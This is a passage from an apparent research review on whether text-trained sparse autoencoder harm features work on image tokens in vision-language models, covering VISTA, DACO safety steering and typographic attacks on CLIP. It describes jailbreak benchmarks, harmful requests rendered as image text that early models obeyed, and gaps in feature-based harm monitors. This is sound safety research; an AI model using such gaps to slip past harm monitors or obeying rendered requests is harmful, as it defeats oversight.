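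Vector length may also exaggerate the early mismatch. Venhoff and colleagues used the raw squared error, which quadruples when a vector doubles in length and the SAE misses the same proportion of it. FVU corrects for this. However, the GPT-4o check, which does not depend on the raw error, also showed poor matches in the early layers.

These results do not settle at which layer a picture becomes meaningful to a language model, because the studies measure different things. Nearby words show that a token contains some information about an object, while low reconstruction error requires the dictionary to account for nearly everything in the token. Low reconstruction error matters more for someone using a text-trained harm feature, and so far the evidence for it comes from the later layers of particular models.

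### Training image tokens to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues then tried to remove the mismatch. Their method, VISTA, keeps the encoder, the language model and the SAEs fixed, and trains the projector with an extra term in the loss:

Total loss = answer loss + average over chosen layers of ‖SAE(v) − v‖²

Here v is an image token's activation at a given layer. The answer loss rewards correct text, as in ordinary training, and the added term penalises image tokens that the text-trained SAE cannot reconstruct. The researchers applied this term to the first five layers, which gave the best balance between feature interpretability and benchmark scores in their tests.

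After this training, image tokens matched the text values for error and sparsity from the first layer, in both Llama and Gemma. To check whether features kept their meaning on images, the researchers used the same kind of test as Venhoff and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. For DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma model, the matching rate roughly tripled on average. It was 0.63 on ordinary pictures and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training data. In more than a third of cases, none of the top three descriptions fitted.

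Training took about 200 hours on A100 graphics processors for the smaller language model and 290 for the larger ones. That is cheap compared with building new dictionaries, since Gemma Scope used about 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. The effect on the model's abilities varied:

| Language model | Encoder | GQA, before → after | POPE accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
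| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 76.6 → 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 81.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 83.1 → 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 76.6 → 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.3 → 79.2 |

"Before" refers to a projector trained without the extra term. Llama improved on both tests, while Gemma's performance fell slightly with DINOv2 and more with CLIP.

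The encoder also affects whether a feature fires on the object it represents. On 380 photographs, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the box around that object. With the smaller Gemma model, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. CLIP reached 64% with the larger Gemma model. A weapon feature that fires on the background may therefore be responding correctly to a weapon elsewhere in the picture, and a researcher who looks only at the tokens covering the weapon could miss that response.

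### Whether the training reveals a shared feature or creates one

VISTA's training directly rewards low reconstruction error, so the low error afterward is not independent evidence of a shared feature. The matching rate is better evidence because the loss contains no feature labels, so nothing in it forces the dog feature in particular to fire on dogs.

Steering provides a causal test. Kravets and colleagues selected the image tokens that cover an object and subtracted that object's text-feature direction from them, or added the direction for a different object:

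v′ = v − 10 × d(old object), or v′ = v + 10 × d(new object)

The test used 100 photographs, the smaller Gemma model and DINOv2. A strong success meant that the description of the object changed as intended and the model invented nothing else. VISTA achieved this in 47 cases for removal and 59 for replacement, compared with 10 for removal and 3 for replacement with an ordinary projector.

Because the language model was frozen, the direction for "dog" already helped produce text about dogs before VISTA's training. The training may have created the link from pictures of dogs to that direction. The poor results with the ordinary projector support this reading, at least for the early layers. They do not rule out a natural link deeper in the model, because the researchers steered Gemma only in its first three layers, where ordinary image tokens fit the dictionary worst.

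This difference matters for a model that developers have already deployed, because a harm feature that fires on a photograph after VISTA's training might not fire in the original model. The result is evidence about the retrained model, and it could still help a developer who wants to build a model that is easier to monitor.

### How well the labels fit

In a post about work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues looked at which text features fire on ordinary pictures when the image tokens haven't been trained to fit those features. They applied SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2B to a LLaVA-style model built on it, using pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard set with 100 categories. They discarded features that appeared more than 1,000 times across the set, then listed the most common remaining features for several categories, with 100 pictures in each.

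The most common layer 0 feature for the 100 dolphin pictures was about cooking recipes and server deployment, and appeared for 30 of them. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared for 88. Skyscraper pictures showed the same change, from a feature for property listings at layer 0 to one for buildings and structures at layer 12.

Some of the later matches were odd. At layer 12, the two most common features for pictures of clouds concerned divine creation (92 pictures) and cloud computing (89 pictures). This may be because the image activates the word "cloud", which then activates its other meanings. Harm features could misfire in the same way, since words such as "shoot" and "bomb" also have harmless uses. For pictures of boys, one of the top features from an SAE trained on the chat version of the model concerned political issues and personal beliefs, which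 have no obvious connection to the pictures.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to name the category from the active features. Its score came close to that of the model's own vision encoder, which was 0.85 out of 1, and layer 10 worked best of the three layers they tried. The features therefore preserve most of the information needed to tell the categories apart. This is limited evidence for interpretability, because a classifier can work well even when the features' labels are wrong. A cloud-computing feature that fires on nearly every picture of a cloud is very useful for recognising clouds, but its label would mislead a person who relied on it.

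Labels can also go out of date when the language model itself learns from images. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, about 5% of features both respond to visual input and have directions among the quarter that changed most. Some of these now represent spatial relations. Removing one feature for "above" at the text positions lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on matching questions, but by only 0.1 on general questions about pictures. The researchers found another group of features tied to reading words in images. They did not look for harm features, so it is unknown whether any changed.

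### When text-like features appear too late

A feature may fire correctly on an image token, but only after the model has finished using that token. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied why models do better on a task in text than on the same task in pictures. They wrote five pairs of tasks, such as counting the bananas in a list or in an image, and tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. For each version of a task, they identified the circuit, the smallest set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance.

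On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. Yet performance held up when the researchers swapped the parts that process the question and produce the answer between the two circuits. When they swapped the parts that process the list or the picture, performance fell to the level seen with random components. Much of the later processing thus works the same way for both kinds of input, and the main difference is in how the model handles the image tokens.

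Nikankin and colleagues then compared each image token with the tokens of the matching text. The similarity rose slowly through the layers and was highest late in the model, after later positions had already taken in much of the information from the image. To test whether this delay matters, they used back-patching. They saved the image tokens' activations from a late layer, then ran the model again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer, so that the remaining layers could use the more text-like version.

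Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on one model's recall of facts about people and landmarks to 17.8 on another's judgement of whether a scene was happy or sad. Back-patching usually helped text prompts less, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the effect. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and report the best, so the gain may be somewhat smaller in practice.

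Gemma 3 showed the same delay even though its language model learned from images during its original training, so late alignment is not limited to text models that gained vision afterwards. If harm follows the same pattern, a harm feature could fire on an image token in a late layer and still have little influence on the answer. This remains a hypothesis because the tasks involved counting, arithmetic, the order of objects, facts and mood, not harm.

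### Newer dictionaries and the missing tests of harm

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) publicly releases SAEs for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) illustrated the release with a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails, which fires on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" in text. A screenshot of a scam message or a photograph of a forged document would be an obvious test of this feature, but no test of these SAEs on image tokens appears to have been published.

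*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trains new SAEs inside Gemma 3's vision encoder, before the images reach the language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trains new SAEs on image tokens at layer 26 of 35 in Gemma 4 E2B. Neither approach, nor the joint training in *Line of Sight*, shows whether features learned from text carry over to image tokens.

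None of the transfer studies tests a set of harmful images. The closest is a single demonstration by Kravets and colleagues, who added a text direction for "danger" to the image tokens covering a dog. This changed the model's answer about whether the dog was safe to approach from yes to no. The result shows that a text direction related to harm can change how a model describes a picture once training has fitted the image tokens to the dictionary, but not that a dangerous dog would activate the feature without intervention.

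Results for dolphins and buildings may not extend to harm. Kravets and colleagues point out that danger has no fixed appearance and can show up as aggression, instability or a hazard in the surroundings. They also warn that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise features. A projector learns from captions and questions, so if these seldom mention weapons or assaults, it gets little training in mapping such pictures to the matching text features.

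For now, a text-trained harm feature's failure to fire on an image is informative only under fairly strict conditions. The SAE should reconstruct the relevant image tokens about as well as it reconstructs text at the same layer, and features for harmless objects in the same photograph should fire as expected. If the knife feature fires on a picture of a stabbing but the violence feature does not, the model may have recognised the object without representing the act. If neither fires, the SAE may be failing to capture what the model represents in the image tokens.

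## Harm features in dictionaries trained on images and text together

A jointly trained dictionary learns from activations on both images and text, which is one way to cover image tokens better. It may contain a single violence feature that fires on both kinds of input, or separate features for violent text and violent images.

Whether text and images share a harm feature matters for monitoring a model. If they do, a researcher can find the feature using text, which is easy to collect and search, and expect it to fire on pictures too. If each has its own feature, a monitor built on the text one will miss harmful pictures.

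In *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the clearest harm-related features in a dictionary of this kind. The features are close to the concepts "violence", "aggressiveness" and "criminal record", and the researchers used the dictionary to make three models safer. However, they measured the response to a picture and its accompanying text together, so their results do not show that these features fire on a picture alone.

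### What makes a harm feature shared

Suppose a jointly trained dictionary has a feature i labelled "violence". To show that it is shared, a researcher needs to vary the picture while the words stay neutral, and vary the words with no picture present. This gives two differences in activation:

image effect = fᵢ(violent picture, neutral question) − fᵢ(matched harmless picture, same question)

text effect = fᵢ(violent text, no picture) − fᵢ(matched harmless text, no picture)

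A shared feature has a clearly positive value on both images and text, over many examples. If the dictionary instead has a separate feature for each, one feature has a positive value on images and a value near zero on text, and the other has the reverse.

The matched picture controls for the rest of the scene, and the neutral question controls for the wording of the prompt. The violent picture should also contain no writing.

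A feature that passes might still affect the output differently for text and images, which only ablation would show. Conversely, separate image and text features may lead to the same behaviour if later layers process them the same way, so finding such a pair does not mean that the model fails to connect violent pictures with violent text.

### How the token mix and dictionary size affect the answer

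An SAE learns the features that most reduce its loss, so whether it contains a shared feature depends partly on how researchers train it. As a simplified example, suppose that all violent text tokens lie along one direction, all violent image tokens lie along another, and c is the cosine similarity between the two directions.

If a single feature has to represent equal numbers of text and image tokens, its best direction is halfway between the text direction and the image direction. It then misses (1 − c)/2 of each token's squared length, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. If nearly all the training tokens are text, the best direction is close to the text direction, and the feature misses about 1 − c² of each image token's squared length.

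| Cosine similarity c | Missed in image tokens, equal mix | Missed in image tokens, nearly all text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 99% |

Two separate features would miss nothing in this simplified case. The sparsity penalty does little to discourage the split, because each token is either text or image and only one of the two features needs to fire on it. The main drawback is that the split uses an extra place in the dictionary. For the same model, a small dictionary may therefore merge the two directions into one feature while a large one splits them.

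Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs of different sizes on CLIP's vision encoder. They scored each feature by how similar its activating images are to one another, with 1 as the maximum. In one late layer, the best feature scored 0.66 when the SAE had as many features as the layer has dimensions, and 0.92 when it had 16 times as many. This suggests that larger dictionaries tend to contain some narrower features, though these SAEs were trained only on images and the scores are only for the best feature in each. A high score is not necessarily desirable for a harm feature, because a general violence feature should fire on pictures that look very different from one another.

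It is easy to misjudge what share of the training tokens comes from images. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from the layer's input. About 60% of their training samples included a picture, but image tokens made up only about 16% of the total, because each picture takes up 256 tokens and each text-only sample has 2,048. In a set of captioned pictures with 576 image tokens and 50 caption tokens each, by contrast, more than 90% of the tokens come from the pictures.

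### Sharing at different depths

*Line of Sight* argues that joint training needs a balance of text and image tokens. Its SAEs were trained on activations from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Each SAE has about 32,000 features and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens from a dataset of 1.2 million captioned images. On average, about five features are active per token.

To measure how often text and images share features, the researchers asked raters to examine randomly chosen features. The raters viewed each feature's text and image examples separately, with activations ranging from weak to strong. They described each set, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. The proportion of features with matching descriptions rose in later layers. The model's own neurons showed the same rise, so the trend probably reflects the model and not just the SAE training.

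This is good evidence of a general trend but weaker evidence about any single feature. The text examples came from a collection of captioned pictures, and the model can use a preceding picture when it processes a caption token, so a feature that fires on the word "boots" may be responding partly to the boots in the picture. Using text without pictures would remove this problem. The features that *Line of Sight* describes also concern ordinary things such as boots, water and baked goods, so it is uncertain whether harm features follow the same trend.

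Yang and colleagues found a similar trend in Gemma 3, where features that combine visual and semantic content emerged only in the higher layers. They also found that features for things that look alike tend to cluster and fire together, and concluded that the language model keeps a distinctly visual space. If so, a picture of a knife might activate features for thin, shiny objects in several layers before it activates any feature that also fires on the word "knife".

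Steering is a causal test of whether text and images share directions. *Line of Sight* averaged the image tokens for each of two object categories and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the result to a picture's image tokens changed the model's description in the intended way. For example, when a picture of hay bales on a farm was steered towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Directions derived from text for the same categories worked no better than random ones. This is strong evidence that text and images do not fully share directions in LLaVA-NeXT, at least among directions that can change how the model describes a picture.

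Image tokens also had less influence in deeper layers. Setting all of them to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, although a fluent but wrong description could still score well on coherence. Steering also became less effective in later layers, which supports the same conclusion. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that, in other models, image tokens come to resemble text only after the model has taken in much of their information.

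The dictionaries also handled images better than text on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy on three tests of questions about images fell only slightly when the researchers replaced the image tokens with their reconstructions, but fell almost to chance when they replaced every token. They think this is because the training text was mainly captions with simple instructions, whereas the tests used harder multiple-choice questions. Harmful requests are also unlike captions, so such a dictionary might represent a photograph of a weapon well but poorly represent the request that accompanies it.

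One category usually involved many features, and a combination of about 20 reproduced most of the steering effect of a category's direction. If violence is also spread across many features, a search for a single violence feature could fail even if many of the components are shared. The dictionary also did little to explain optimised pixel perturbations, which changed hundreds of features with no clear connection to the attack's target.

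### The overlap test in LLaVA 1.5

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared features for the same object in text and images more directly. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5 while the model captioned pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then asked the model to define an object, such as a clock, without showing it a picture. Separately, they showed it a picture of the object and asked for a description without naming it.

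For each case, Olson and colleagues took the most active 1% of features. The two sets overlapped for nearly all the objects they examined. They interpret this as a sign that LLaVA may map text and images to a shared space, but they call the result qualitative and say it needs further validation.

The main weakness is that the features for the picture came from the model's written response, not from the image tokens. If the model writes that the picture shows a clock, it then processes its own words about clocks, so the overlap may show only that two pieces of text about clocks activate similar features.

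Comparing mismatched objects would also help, because any two English descriptions probably share features for grammar and style. The definition of a clock might therefore overlap considerably with the description of a dog. To show that a feature passes the test for being shared, the researchers would need to measure it on the image tokens, or on the last token of the prompt before the model starts its answer.

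### How DACO builds its dictionary

Luo and colleagues' method, DACO, starts from a list of named concepts, unlike the other joint dictionaries. This makes harm-related features easier to find, because the researchers do not have to inspect thousands of unlabelled ones.

They took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, which gave them 15,661 concepts. For each one, they searched a collection of about three million captioned pictures for pairs that matched the concept. CLIP scored how well the concept's name matched the caption (s_text) and the picture (s_image), and the researchers combined the two scores:

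distance = √( −(ln s_image + ln s_text) )

A smaller distance means a better match. The formula gives a smaller distance when both parts of a pair match than when only one does. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two scores of 0.5, but they give a distance of 1.55 instead of 1.18. The researchers kept the 50 best pairs for each concept and chose another 50 at random from the worst quarter. The full set contains over 400,000 pairs.

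They next ran each pair through the vision-language model and recorded the activation at the last token. The vector for concept c is the difference between two averages:

d(c) = mean activation on matching pairs − mean activation on poorly matching pairs

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then rated the concepts as desirable or undesirable. Undesirable concepts were sensitive or harmful ones that the steering should remove.

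The concept vectors also served as the starting directions for the SAE's features, which Luo and colleagues call atoms. Training on activations from captioned pictures then adjusted the features. The SAE for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 14,336 features, so at least 1,325 of the concepts started without a feature of their own. This initialisation improved reconstruction. At layer 19, the better of two SAE designs explained 90.3% of the variance, compared with 86.5% with a standard initialisation.

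Training can move a feature away from its starting concept, so the researchers relabelled the features after training. They averaged the vectors of the highest-ranked undesirable concepts and labelled a feature undesirable if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 to that average. They labelled desirable features in the same way. They also gave some features more specific names by finding the nearest individual concept.

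### The features behind the labels

To show what the features respond to, Luo and colleagues took three queries from JailBreakV-28K and listed the features that activated most strongly at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. JailBreakV-28K is a benchmark of harmful requests, paired with images, that are designed to get past a model's safeguards.

When a query asked for unlicensed advice, the strongest features included those nearest to "computer system", "aggressiveness" and "violence". For a query about economic harm, they included "criminal record", "aggressiveness" and "trial". A query about violence activated "aggressiveness", "criminal record" and "shooting script". Luo and colleagues conclude that the features match the intent of the queries.

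Some of the listed features plausibly represent harm, but the top nine for the economic-harm query also included "quotation", "localization" and "capitalization", which have no obvious link to it. A shooting script is a film document, so its only link to violence may be the word "shooting". The same "aggressiveness" feature appeared for all three queries, despite their different subjects. It may represent hostile intent in general, or it may respond to the commanding style that such prompts often use. Comparing each query with a harmless one in the same style would help to distinguish these explanations.

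### Steering with desirable and undesirable features

DACO steers the model as it writes. At each of layers 15 to 19, it passes the activation z of the current token through the SAE, which gives an activation cᵢ for every feature i with direction dᵢ. It then changes z as follows:

z′ = z − Σ cᵢ dᵢ (undesirable features) + 0.7 × Σ dᵢ (desirable features)

The first sum removes the contribution of every active undesirable feature, and the second adds a fixed amount of every desirable one. For example, suppose a feature labelled undesirable has an activation of 3, a desirable one has 0, and an unlabelled one has 1. After steering, their contributions are 0, 0.7 and 1. The method steers only the first 50 tokens of the answer.

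Luo and colleagues compared DACO with three alternatives. The first adds a safety instruction to the prompt. The second, activation addition, adds 10 desirable concept vectors and subtracts 10 undesirable ones. The third, oblique projection, breaks the activation into the original concept vectors and removes the undesirable part, without an SAE. Another model, Qwen3Guard, scored each answer as 1 for safe, 0.5 for controversial or 0 for unsafe. MMMU measures how well the model answers difficult questions about images, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model declines.

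| Method (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | MM-SafetyBench safety | JailBreakV-28K safety | MMMU accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.652 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.09 |
| Safety instruction | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.516 | 0.22 |
| Activation addition | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.441 | 0.18 |
| Oblique projection | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.496 | 0.12 |
| DACO | 0.984 | 0.841 | 0.521 | 0.11 |

DACO had the best safety scores and lost less accuracy than the other two steering methods. Results were similar for two other models. In LLaVA 1.6, for example, the JailBreakV-28K score rose from 0.203 to 0.803 and MMMU accuracy fell from 0.346 to 0.331. DACO increased generation time per token by about 15%.

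Scores from a second judge, based on the RoBERTa language model, also showed a large improvement. But its average score for unsteered Qwen2.5-VL on MM-SafetyBench was 0.442, far below Qwen3Guard's 0.652. The exact size of the improvement is therefore less certain than its direction.

The results are strong evidence that DACO can make these models safer. They are weaker evidence about the harm features, because the second part of the steering rule adds the same desirable directions to every token, whatever the picture or request contains. Luo and colleagues found that strengthening this addition made answers safer but lowered MMMU accuracy. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this constant steering towards safe answers.

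Oblique projection raised both safety scores without adding anything, which suggests that removing harmful content also helps. However, it uses a different dictionary from DACO. To isolate the contribution of DACO's harm features, the researchers could remove the undesirable features without adding the desirable ones, and compare this with removing the same number of random features of similar strength.

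### Whether DACO's features respond to the picture

Both the concept vectors and the query analysis use the last token of an input that combines an image with text, so violent words in a request could activate the "violence" feature even if the image contributed nothing. In an example query that Luo and colleagues print in full, the text itself states the harmful request.

The training pairs have the same ambiguity. If a picture of a fight has the caption "two men fighting", the concept is in both the image and the text, and the difference between averages cannot show how much each contributed. In principle, a concept vector could come almost entirely from the captions.

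An additional experiment suggests that images are useful but not essential in building the concept vectors. With vectors built from text alone, DACO scored 0.848 on JailBreakV-28K with the second judge, compared with 0.903 for the full method and 0.564 with no steering. Text alone therefore provided about 84% of the gain. This could mean that text and images share many harm-related directions, or equally that the benchmark's written requests contain enough harm for a text direction to work.

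A researcher could test whether the "violence" feature is shared by measuring its activation in each of the four conditions in the definition above. The table shows the activations to expect under three explanations.

| Input | Responds only to words | Responds only to pictures | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent picture, neutral question | Low | High | High |
| Matched harmless picture, same question | Low | Low | Low |
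| Violent text, no picture | High | Low | High |
| Matched harmless text, no picture | Low | Low | Low |

The first two rows are the image-only test that the DACO results lack. The researcher could ask the same neutral question about both pictures, such as "What is shown here?", and then read the feature at the last token, where DACO normally operates, because neither the question nor the picture contains harmful words.

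Measuring the feature's activation on the image tokens as well would show whether it is active where the violence appears. But the concept vectors come from the last token, so the researcher would first need to check how well the SAE reconstructs image tokens. Its reconstruction of the text-only rows would also need checking, because the training data paired captions with pictures.

DACO's test of over-refusal hints at a response to images. The test uses MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless requests with pictures that might seem risky. In one example, the user wants an advertisement for a family beach and the picture includes cigarettes. Both the unsteered and steered models wrote the advertisement, but the steered one added a warning about smoking. However, the steering itself pushes answers towards caution, and the example has no matched picture without cigarettes for comparison.

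### Random baselines and the meaning of labels

Even if a harm feature passes the test for sharing, a researcher needs some assurance that it is not an accident of the SAE. One way to check is to compare the features with random directions. Olson and colleagues did this for the DINOv2 encoder by looking for features that fire on all the members of a natural group. They defined the coverage of a feature as

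coverage = classes that activate the feature / classes in the smallest WordNet group that contains them all

Among 491,520 SAE features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions. SAEs therefore find real visual categories, such as warships, far more often than random directions do, although features with coverage this high made up only about 0.1% of the total.

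Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison for DACO's concept vectors. For the 1% of concepts rated most desirable, 72.3% of nearest neighbours were also in that 1%, compared with about 1% for random neighbours, so the ratings correspond to real clusters in the activations. But the test covers desirable concepts, and harmful ones may be more scattered.

Common measures of SAE quality do not show whether people can understand the features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on three vision encoders. They had a language model explain each feature from captions of image patches and the feature's activations on those patches. A language model then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other patches. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. They validated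 this score in a user study.

They found that the established measures, including reconstruction, sparsity and the image-similarity score that Pach and colleagues used, did not correlate with one another or with the new score. This is surprising because people agreed with the image-similarity score in 79% of comparisons when Pach and colleagues tested it. The two scores may capture different aspects of interpretability. Either way, DACO's better reconstruction is not evidence that a feature close to "violence" is correctly named.

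### Stability across training runs

A harm feature is also less useful if it disappears when researchers train the SAE again. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. For each sampled feature, Li found the one with the best-matching direction in another SAE, removed each in turn, and compared the changes in the encoder's output:

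error = Σ ‖change from match − change from original‖² / Σ ‖change from original‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li used SAEs with random directions or shuffled the matches. Many features therefore reflect something real in the encoder, but in some settings most features have no close equivalent in another training run.

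Li also tested copies of each SAE that kept every feature's direction but swapped the encoder weights that determine when features fire. Each feature had a perfect match in direction, but none of the pairs passed. This matters for DACO because it labels features by direction alone. A direction close to "violence" shows what a feature adds to the model's activations when it fires, but not which inputs make it fire.

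Starting every training run from the same concept vectors might make DACO's features more stable than those in Li's experiments. A direct test would be to repeat the training with several seeds and check whether the "violence" feature fires on the same inputs each time and has the same effect when removed.

### Interference between steered features

Features that raise accuracy when changed separately may lower it when changed together. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) trained an SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B and selected two sets of features related to visual reasoning. Doubling the activations of one set on the image tokens raised accuracy on simple visual puzzles by 0.37 percentage points. Changing both sets together lowered accuracy by 1.71 points and altered 14.9% of the answers, even though Zhou matched the overall size of the two changes.

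Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other because their directions overlap. But the comparison may be flawed, because the method multiplies each feature's contribution by a scale, which was 2 for the single set and 0.5 for the combined one. By Zhou's formula, a scale of 0.5 halves the contributions, so accuracy may have fallen because the model lost useful information. A fairer test would amplify both sets with a smaller scale, such as 1.5, which raises each contribution by as much as 0.5 lowers it.

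Interference is still a reasonable concern for DACO because it changes many features at five layers at once. MMMU accuracy fell from 0.546 to 0.521, which suggests that the side effects on general questions are modest. But this score averages over many subjects, so it could hide a larger loss on pictures that legitimately involve violence or crime, such as news photographs or medical images. Removing the undesirable features might also remove information the model needs to describe these pictures.

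## Harmful words shown in a picture

A picture of a gun and a picture of the word "gun" may activate the same harm feature in different ways. A model recognises the gun by its shape, but it reads the word by identifying the letters and linking them to a meaning.

The difference matters for safety because early open vision-language models often complied with harmful requests rendered as text in an image. A model may comply because it doesn't read the words, reads them too late, or reads them without treating them as the user's request. Each explanation predicts a different activation pattern for a text harm feature, but no one appears to have published measurements of these patterns.

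### CLIP neurons for objects and their names

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to both an object and its written name (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). The main example in OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, is a "Spider-Man" neuron that fires on a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book character.

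One of these neurons responds to hate speech and sexual content. Another responds to pictures of the words "terrorism" and "attack", but also to "Islam" and "Muslim". A monitor built on that second neuron would flag harmless religious text, because the neuron has learned both the concept of terrorism and an association with Islam from internet data.

Other neurons respond to spelling more than meaning. For example, a neuron for the ending "-ing" fires roughly according to how closely the letters match it. Goh and colleagues suspect such neurons help CLIP represent text it cannot fully read.

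Because the same neurons respond to objects and their written names, words in a picture can cause a model to misclassify it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, adding the word "trash" to 1,000 ordinary pictures made a simple classifier choose "waste container" for 95.4% of them, and adding "shark" made it choose "great white shark" for 62.2%. Adding "rifle" also caused errors, so a model can classify a picture as a weapon when it contains the word but no weapon.

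### Reading without recognising

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested whether CLIP's image encoder alone could match photographs with pictures of their written category names. It chose correctly for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing. When the names were given as text to CLIP's text encoder instead, the scores were 37.3% and 56.7%. The image encoder therefore connects written words with the things they name, but only loosely.

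CLIP can also read strings that have no meaning. Given a picture of a string, it found the matching typed string among 20,000 candidates 76% of the time for real words and 62% for random letters. Its reading must therefore depend partly on the letters themselves.

Materzyńska and colleagues then trained two linear projections of CLIP's output, one to keep information about spelling and the other to remove it.

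| Version of CLIP | Matching pictures of real words to typed words | Classifying ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| Spelling kept | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| Spelling removed | 1.4% | 50.4% |

The first projection works well for reading text but is almost useless for recognising objects, and the second does roughly the opposite. This is strong evidence that CLIP's output represents spelling and objects in largely separate directions, even though some individual neurons respond to both.

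Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found that information about the object in a picture built up gradually across CLIP's layers, while information about a word added to the picture appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. They added a misleading word to each picture and trained simple classifiers at every layer to name either the object or the word. The classifiers read CLIP's class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the whole picture.

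A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carried information about the words to the class token. On a version of ImageNet with 100 categories, removing the contributions of at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%.

This defence changes only the class token. Vision-language models usually pass the patch vectors to the projector instead, so the language model could still receive the words. The experiment shows how CLIP misclassifies images, but not that removing these heads would stop a vision-language model from reading a harmful request.

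### Sparse autoencoders and written words

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used SAE features to reduce the same errors. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of the model. To find features for writing, they compared each feature's average activation on pictures with and without added words, and kept feature j if

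average fⱼ(with words) > average fⱼ(without words) + 1

They added features with similar directions, bringing the total to 495, or about 1% of the dictionary. They then set all 495 to zero and measured how often CLIP still named the object correctly on three sets of pictures with misleading words. The table compares the results with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that changes the text side of CLIP.

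| Method | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Removing the features helped on all three sets and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues describe the result as state of the art, but used on its own, their method beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by 0.01. The stronger finding is that a small group of SAE features accounts for much of the damage that written words do but contributes little to recognizing objects.

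The selection rule favours features that respond to writing in general. If the added words were spread evenly over 100 categories, and a shared rifle feature rose by 20 only when the word was "rifle", its average would rise by 0.2, below the threshold of 1. The dictionary may therefore contain features that fire on both a weapon and its name but are not among the 495.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a form of transcoder with a separate encoder for each attention head, so that no feature could mix the outputs of several heads. Some of the resulting features fired on pictures that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, while others fired on pictures that had only similar writing in common, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

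The large majority of features in some attention heads were of one type. When Liu and colleagues shifted the attention of the text-reading heads away from the picture's patches, accuracy improved by up to 46.9% on pictures with misleading words and fell by up to 1% on ordinary pictures. "Tamron" and "Tabor" look similar but have unrelated meanings, so a feature that fires on the written word "gun" could likewise be responding to its letters rather than its meaning. Testing the feature on "gum", which has similar letters, and "pistol", which has a similar meaning, would help distinguish the two.

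### Compliance with rendered requests
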